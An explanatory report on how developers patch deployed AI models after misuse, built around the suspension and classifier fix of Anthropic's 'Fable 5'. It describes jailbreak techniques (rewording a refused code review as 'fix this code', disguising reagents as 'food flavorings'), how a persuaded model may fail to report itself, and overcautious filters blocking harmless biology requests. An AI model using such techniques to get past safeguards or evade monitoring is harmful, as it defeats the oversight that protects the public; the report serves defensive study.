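# Patching Deployed Generative Models After Misuse Is Discovered

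## What can be changed in a model after release

Generative AI models produce text, images or code in response to requests. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run them as online services and continue to change them after release. Sometimes they have to respond to misuse, for example after a user finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) or a regulator objects to what the system produces. A patch is a targeted change to any part of a deployed AI system, meant to stop a specific unwanted behaviour.

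The term "patch" comes from software, where a patch replaces faulty code, and it applies more loosely to AI. A large model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers can change most of the components around the model faster than they can change the weights.

### The path of a request

Someone who asks a chatbot to look for security holes in a piece of software may maintain that software or may want to break into it, and the request will often be worded the same way in either case.

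The system prompt is a set of written instructions from the developer that the service places before the user's message each time the model is used. Developers can edit it without training the model, though testing an edit takes longer than writing it. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Engineers investigating complaints about quality then removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. Restoring an earlier version of a system after a faulty change is called a rollback. The company now runs a broad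 set of tests on each model for every edit to that prompt, and adds a waiting period and a gradual release when an edit might make the model less capable.

A safety classifier may then examine the message. This is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful; one that reads requests is called an input filter. Developers change a classifier by retraining it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, started out with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question, because the company feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company loosened that filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules,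 retrained the classifier and checked the result.

The revision shrank the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that developers let a classifier block so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a Fable 5 safeguard blocks a harmless request (a false positive), the system sends it to a less capable model (a fallback) instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% after the change. The company gave no percentage for harmful requests, but said the classifier still generally triggers on them.

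If the message passes, it reaches the model. A developer can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a lighter method, which trains a short prefix of numbers that goes in front of every input and leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods are model patches, which change the model's own computation through its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on a request) or a learned prefix. Training a new model is the slowest and most thorough option.

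After any such change, the developer has to test the new behaviour and run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works and that earlier fixes still hold. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested whether the model's safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier testing periods (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A model can score misleadingly well on old attacks if it has trained on similar ones. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacking program that had supplied no training data (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

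Another classifier can check the answer before the user sees it, but it can miss harmful content if it checks the answer alone. In the work behind Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the output look harmless without the question. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but required 50% more computation. The company then added a first-stage detector that uses little computation. It looks for signs of harmful content in the model's activations and sends only suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required. Because the detector only reads the activations, it is a filter and not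 a model patch. When Anthropic published the results, over 1,700 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

The last controls apply to the account. Anthropic can warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). It can also steer a single conversation by adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Closing an account requires no retraining, but other customers can still use the same technique.

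### What a filter leaves in place

Much of what people call patching a model is changing the classifiers around it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak and a US government order, then brought it back in July 2026 with a retrained classifier as the fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the model shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's underlying model therefore has the same skill at finding and exploiting software flaws that makes Mythos 5 dangerous if misused, and the safeguards keep the public from reaching it.

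A filter lowers the chance that a harmful request reaches the model or that a harmful answer reaches the user, but it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. An attacker who finds wording that the filter misses has only the model's trained refusals left to overcome. The filter also works only inside the service that runs it, so anyone with a copy of the weights can use them without it, whereas a patch to the weights is included in any copy of the patched weights.

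Filters have a large practical advantage, though, because retraining a filter does not change the model's answers to requests that get through. A badly retrained filter will block too much or too little, but it cannot make the model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

The difference also affects how to read test results. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output, and it depends heavily on which layers were active during the test. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%, a figure for the model and filters together. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its Astra system card on the model without its production safeguards, and noted that these tests measure only one layer. Because the two companies tested different layers, comparing their numbers is of very little use.

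### No line of code holds the fault

Claude Code also had an ordinary software fault in the same spring as its prompt trouble. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the tool forgetful. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and engineers took more than a week to find it. But the fault had an identifiable cause in the code, and correcting it on April 10 fixed the problem.

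A model's errors have no specific location that developers can edit. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that training on a correction produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to every weight in the model, and nobody knows in advance which adjustments matter. Too small a change corrects the answer to only one particular wording of a question, while too large a change also alters answers to other questions. For example, a model that has just learned that Rishi Sunak is prime minister of the United Kingdom may also name him as prime minister of India. In safety work, changing too little leaves variants of an attack open, and changing too much blocks harmless requests. The problem is worse in large models, which spread what they have learned across the whole network. *An Empirical Study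 of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) gives this as a reason why faults are hard to locate and repairs risk side effects.

Mitchell's group also tried leaving the model unchanged and keeping corrections in a separate list that the system consults when a relevant topic comes up. Such a list can hold thousands of corrections with less interference than they would cause inside the weights. Developers who patch a classifier today get a similar benefit.

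How a safety fix leaks is measurable. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmless lookalikes rose too, to over 20%. "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, is a lookalike of this kind. The researchers explain the link with a proportionality:

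ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful prompt in the training data, x′ is any other prompt, and K measures how strongly a training step on x carries over to x′. K was high between harmful prompts and the harmless prompts that resemble them, and it stayed high throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also partly taught it to refuse the harmless ones. The proposed remedy is to add a training stage before refusal training that teaches the model to tell the two apart.

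Changes to a model can also affect cases well beyond those that resemble the target. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI trained one optional personality, "Nerdy", to be playful, and unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common under Nerdy, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the data for later training. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the developers added a written instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The habit remained in the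 model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

Training a model on a narrow task can also produce bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The quick cures reported in earlier work largely disappeared after controlling for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 open models across 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who checks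 a patch with a single safety score could therefore easily miss the damage.

An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six such updates to small open models and counted these failures, called negative flips. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey. None of the warning signs that Sheng and Lu tried predicted the flips across all tasks and updates. These updates were whole new versions, and a small patch should cause fewer flips, but the only way to find out is to run the old questions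 again.

### Speed, reliability and auditability

Patches at different layers can be compared on three measures. The first is speed, the time from the report of a problem to a working fix. A change that the developer ships and then withdraws does not count as a fix. Diagnosis can take up much of the time, as it did with the goblins. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new jailbreaks, which should shorten the wait before work begins but does not shorten the testing afterwards.

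Assessing a patch's reliability means testing it on the reported attack, variants of that attack and harmless requests. In an invented example, a jailbreak always worked before the patch. The patch now stops 99 of 100 exact copies of the attack and 60 of 100 variants, and it blocks 5 more harmless requests per 1,000. The attack success rate is therefore 1% for copies and 40% for variants. A developer could truthfully announce the 1% figure, but attackers can reword the attack. If each variant independently has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

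Suppose the service receives a million harmless requests a day and 100 attacks, all of them variants (these numbers are also invented). The patch stops 60 attacks and blocks 5,000 harmless requests, about 83 for each attack it stops. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the attackers want a biological weapon, but not if they want rude jokes. A fallback makes the wrongful blocks less harmful, because the blocked user still gets an answer. These blocks are also easy to overlook, since a test with 200 harmless prompts would show only one extra block on average. Real filters have operated in this range. Anthropic reported 3.8 extra refusals per 1,000 harmless queries for its first Constitutional Classifiers, and measured 0.5 per 1,000 for the newer system over a month of real traffic.

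Auditability is whether an outsider can tell what changed and test it, and written instructions are the easiest to audit. Anthropic posts dated system prompts for its Claude apps on its *System prompts* documentation page, where a reader can compare two versions line by line. Those updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. With a classifier or unpublished weights, an outsider can only send the same requests before and after a change and compare the answers, which requires having saved the earlier ones.

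A patch record would help. Each dated entry would state what the developer changed, why, how the developer tested the change and what it made worse. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a change log with six entries from its first month, but they list only edits to the document: corrected scores on a health test, clearer wording and new appendices. None records a change to Astra or its classifiers.

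## Claude Fable 5, 2026: a jailbreak answered with a new classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, switched it off for every user on June 12, and brought it back on July 1 with a retrained safety classifier. The announced fix changed only the classifier, not the model itself. A government order caused the suspension, so the length of the outage is a poor guide to how long the fix took.

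### From launch to return

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market. They found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a June 11 call with White House officials about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

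Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to get the model withdrawn. A source at the company described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because of an unspecified national security threat.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a Commerce Department export control that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality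 in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington over the weekend for talks. The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, June 16, although Politico reported two days later that the two sides were working on a deal. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department withdrew all controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline.

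### How much of the delay was engineering

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it did not say when the retraining started or finished. Amazon had reported the jailbreak to the company by about June 11, and government testers had tried the new classifier by June 30. Diagnosis, retraining and testing therefore took about 19 days at most, and possibly far less.

Several details suggest that negotiation took up much of the time. The controls also covered Mythos 5, and the government let some customers have that model back four days before it lifted the controls. The new classifier does not explain this, because Anthropic presented it as a change to Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls also set terms that went well beyond this jailbreak. Reporting on the letter for Reuters, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with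 the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back. S&P Global (2026) described the whole period as roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations.

Some of the talks were technical, though. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and worked with officials while training the classifier. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those. As long as officials held to that demand, finishing the classifier sooner would probably not have ended the suspension.

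### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public description of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic privately sent her the Amazon paper. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) and wrote more code with deliberate vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", which worked. It took the researchers several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

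The second request produces much of the same information as the first would, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. A script that tests the repair may also have to trigger the original flaw, which makes it similar to an exploit, the code an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

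Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Those that could identify the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models the company listed for the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. The company had said on June 12 that other public models could find these flaws without a bypass.

Moussouris appeared at the time to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen whom to send it to. Other security researchers signed an open letter against the controls without having seen the paper. Anyone else judging how serious the jailbreak was has to rely on Moussouris, Anthropic or officials, all of whom had taken a side.

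### What the classifier is meant to block

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list, in four categories, of what its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to stop. Two of the categories cover "dual-use" work, which helps both defenders and attackers.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all requests |
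| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, analysing malware | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

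Requests to find vulnerabilities are the hardest to classify. A request is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find the flaw and low-risk if other models could find it too. The user's wording may be identical in both cases, because the category depends on the code the user pastes in and on what competing models can do that month. A classifier can also examine the model's output, which helps, but it would still have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find.

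Anthropic handles this uncertainty with the safety margin, which covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic said in its launch post that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including those who never asked about security, so a programmer who repairs vulnerabilities all day would presumably have triggered the safeguards far more often.

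At launch, blocked requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop quoted Anthropic's assessment that Opus 4.8 was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" at cybersecurity, which is why the company was willing to let it answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the developer had turned the fallback on. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

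Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they get past the filter. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, such as a working exploit for a certain type of flaw. A universal jailbreak goes further than either. Before launch, outside testers, the US and British governments and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding one.

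Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor. That is easy to accept for the repairs, since the published list puts fixing simple or known flaws under benign use. It is harder to accept for the exploit, because writing exploits is on the high-risk list and Anthropic states that it blocks their automatic generation. The company still called the finding minor because the technique had not given access to anything beyond the abilities of weaker models. The classification therefore depends on how capable those models are as well as on what the technique got Fable 5 to write.

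### What "over 99%" covers

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in more than 99% of cases. The company added that when an attempt gets through, the answer may contain some information but too little detail to help an attacker.

The announcement does not give the number of attempts behind the figure. To be 95% confident that a technique succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 470 with one. Anthropic can run thousands of tests, so the sample may well have been large enough, but readers cannot check this.

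The company also did not define a "case". It could mean the Amazon researchers' own prompts on their own code, the same prompts on new code, or a range of rewordings. The figure would be least informative under the first meaning, since developers commonly train a filter on the attack it is supposed to stop. Rewordings matter more than usual here because programmers ask for repairs in many ways, few of which would sound suspicious. A filter that recognised only "fix this code" would be easy to get around, but blocking every request of this kind would stop a good part of normal programming.

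Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A filter keyed to the exact prompts of one paper would be unlikely to do this, so the classifier has probably learned something broader. This evidence is only indirect, and it does not show how often reworded prompts succeed.

Anthropic mentioned one outside check, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic summarized the testers' opinion without giving a method or a score. Because that opinion covers both versions, it doesn't support the 99% figure or the claim that the new classifier is better.

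CAISI's role is also puzzling because it seems to have both supplied the expertise behind the shutdown and rated the original safeguards very highly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the June order had rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether the export control bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported. Both accounts of CAISI's role can be true, since a model can be dangerous enough to worry about even with strong safeguards. CAISI's own findings would settle the question, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic quoted any figures from them.

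Blocked users can still get help, because the new classifier sends their requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. For the code in the Amazon paper, the patch may therefore have changed little except which model answers. It would make a real difference if someone used the same approach on code whose flaws only Fable 5 can find. The 99% figure concerns the technique in the report, and Anthropic published no separate result for that harder case.

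### The price for defenders

Anthropic did not quantify the extra false positives in coding and debugging, so outsiders cannot calculate how many harmless requests the patch blocks for each attack it stops. The company promised to refine the classifier.

Moussouris had predicted this drawback during the suspension, arguing that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests and that any fix would make the model worse at repairing bugs. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris pointed out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so a defender whose request trips the filter has to use a weaker model. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without a filter.

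The argument is strong on the direction of the effect, which Anthropic concedes, but the size is less certain. A defender who falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets a capable assistant, and Anthropic's own comparison of the models implies that its answers may be just as good for simple flaws. The loss falls on people with difficult code, where Fable 5's extra ability would have helped. Their requests are also the ones that most resemble what Anthropic wants to block.

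### Could Anthropic simply have fixed it?

Officials blamed Anthropic for the suspension. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (reported in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first said the issue was not real and that the company would do nothing (*They screwed us*, 2026).

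People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull the model within 90 minutes. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, which weakens this defence. Anthropic may not have known at first that the government meant the same jailbreak, but by that evening it had reviewed a demonstration and correctly guessed that it did.

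The deadline weakens the officials' version in turn. Even with the Amazon paper, Anthropic could hardly have written new training data, retrained a classifier and tested it in an hour and a half, so a demand on June 12 to fix or remove the model was in practice a demand to remove it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough to avoid the controls. A voluntary pause would have cut off Fable 5's users just as completely, but Anthropic could presumably have ended it once the new classifier was ready, without waiting for a licence decision.

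A disagreement about risk underlay the dispute over who said what. Anthropic pointed to the jailbreak's actual output, a handful of simple findings that other models could match. Officials were concerned with the model behind the filter. One told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Officials also told Fox Business that the jailbreak had given access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this, and it does not match Moussouris's reading of the paper.

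The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the reported results but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. The Amazon researchers worked with known and planted vulnerabilities. They could show that Fable 5 will repair code it should have declined to review, but not whether the same request would have led it to flaws that no other model finds. Anthropic would have needed to run the prompts on much harder code to rule that out. It stated that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but published no such experiment.

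Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote on June 12 that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. This is a convincing answer to officials who wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Sacks asked only for a fix to this particular jailbreak, which could be worth making even if Anthropic was right to oppose a recall. Anthropic did roughly what he asked by the end of the month, though the change left programmers worse off.

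Some of the urgency may have come from intelligence that the government has not made public. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in talks with the company (both in Nolan). Without agreed criteria, each side could call the same finding trivial or grave. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

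### Loosening the biology filter

The cybersecurity patch made a filter stricter under pressure. Two months after launch, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in the opposite direction.

Anthropic explained that the launch filter was broad because dangerous work in biology is hard to tell from ordinary research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Captopril, a blood pressure drug, came out of research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Blocking nearly everything avoided those judgements but produced some odd results. Moussouris wrote mockingly of bee flatulence setting off a bioweapons filter.

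Developers who narrow such a filter have to make the judgements they had put off. Before retraining the classifier, staff added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to its written rules, which Anthropic calls its "constitution".

Written rules are useful because a doctor, for example, can read one about lab results and object to it, whereas nobody can usefully comment on a classifier's weights. But the rules only guide the training, and the finished classifier may apply them wrongly, so developers still have to test it on real requests.

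The August 7 update, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%, mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so the company considers Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for these requests.

The biology revision took several weeks, while the cybersecurity patch took about 19 days at most, probably in part because its task was easier. Developers can stop one reported technique quickly if they accept more false positives. To reduce false positives, they have to find out case by case which requests they can safely allow, and a mistake could help someone build a weapon. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a filter tightened in a hurry may keep blocking too many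 harmless requests for some time.

In August, Anthropic defended Fable 5's broad launch filter as better than waiting for more precise safeguards, saying that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It has since accepted that kind of delay for later models. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

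## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale: deciding how urgent a fix is

Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak directly from its investor Amazon. Most people who find a way past a model's safeguards have no such connection, but they can send the developer a report or join a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Developers also look for misuse by monitoring how customers use their models. Someone then has to decide which findings need an immediate fix and which can wait.

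### Reports, bounties and secrecy

Anthropic's record of its voluntary commitments lists a public form for security flaws, two private bounty programmes (one for model safety, one for security) and an email address for users to report jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, the company opened another programme, for jailbreaks of that model's cybersecurity safeguards. This programme pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same technique to other developers.

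Such openness is rare, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. They write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the companies admit only selected researchers, require an NDA and grade submissions against criteria the researchers cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks even after it has fixed them. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and these agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may warn the others.

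Developers use NDAs to keep a working technique away from attackers until the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose but object to secrecy without an end date. Under the older custom in software security, researchers kept quiet for a few months and could still tell affected parties privately.

Google gives a different reason, that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark a single answer as unsafe with these buttons but cannot describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI sends people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two writers suspect that developers also fear lawsuits, since a logged report could help a plaintiff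 prove negligence. This is a guess, but legal scholars have warned of the incentive since 2024.

Any Claude user can report a weapons-related jailbreak to Anthropic by email, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report one. But they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team, which suggests that email is a poor substitute for a proper reporting channel.

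### Monitoring by self-assessment

Reports depend on well-meaning people finding a jailbreak and choosing to share it. Developers have to examine a model's traffic to catch customers who are already misusing it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

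A separate monitoring model would have to reread the whole conversation, but Claude can reuse the intermediate results that the servers still hold from processing it. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, puts the added computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate monitors.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger AI classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possible misuse and 94% of those marked as high priority. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so misuse that both systems miss does not lower them.

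A 1% false-positive rate also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day and 1,000 harmful ones (invented numbers). Self-assessment would flag 780 of the harmful conversations and 10,000 of the harmless ones, so only about 7% of flags would be right. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff. If errors are independent, a customer who has ten harmless conversations in a day has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of three or more false flags. But errors often won't be independent. For example, a company that analyses malware could trigger the same false alarm every day.

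The grouping has turned up cases that other tools missed. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer, and in September found a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams. The method also catches more violations when it uses a larger model. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate.

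*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that a prompt that has persuaded the model to help may also persuade it not to report the conversation. A separate classifier is less capable but has not been exposed to the same persuasion. In Anthropic's own tests, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which message had caused a block and reword it, so Anthropic runs the assessment in the background, where attackers can't see its results, and uses it alongside its other classifiers.

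Monitoring also fails when it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal-use setting that disabled both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Customers who do not let Anthropic keep their conversations are also harder to monitor. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company began a public beta of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

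### Four scores and a level

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), published in July 2026, is meant to help developers and governments agree on how serious a jailbreak is. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock cybersecurity abilities. Graders score each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
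| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to guess |

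The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives an initial level: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. With G, B, W and D for the four axes in the order of the table, the rule is:

If G = 0, level = 0. Otherwise, initial level = band(G + B + W + D), and final level ≥ initial level.

Scoring stops if a jailbreak's capability gain is zero. Without that rule, a well-known, easy jailbreak that gave the attacker nothing new could score enough points on the other axes to look moderately serious.

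Above zero, a high score on one axis can offset low scores on others. In an invented example, a technique that gives experts a dramatic advantage but is narrow, laborious and secret scores 4, 1, 0 and 0. Another that gives a slight advantage but is public and fairly easy to use scores 1, 1, 1 and 2. Both total 5, so both get the same initial level, although most security teams would probably worry more about the first.

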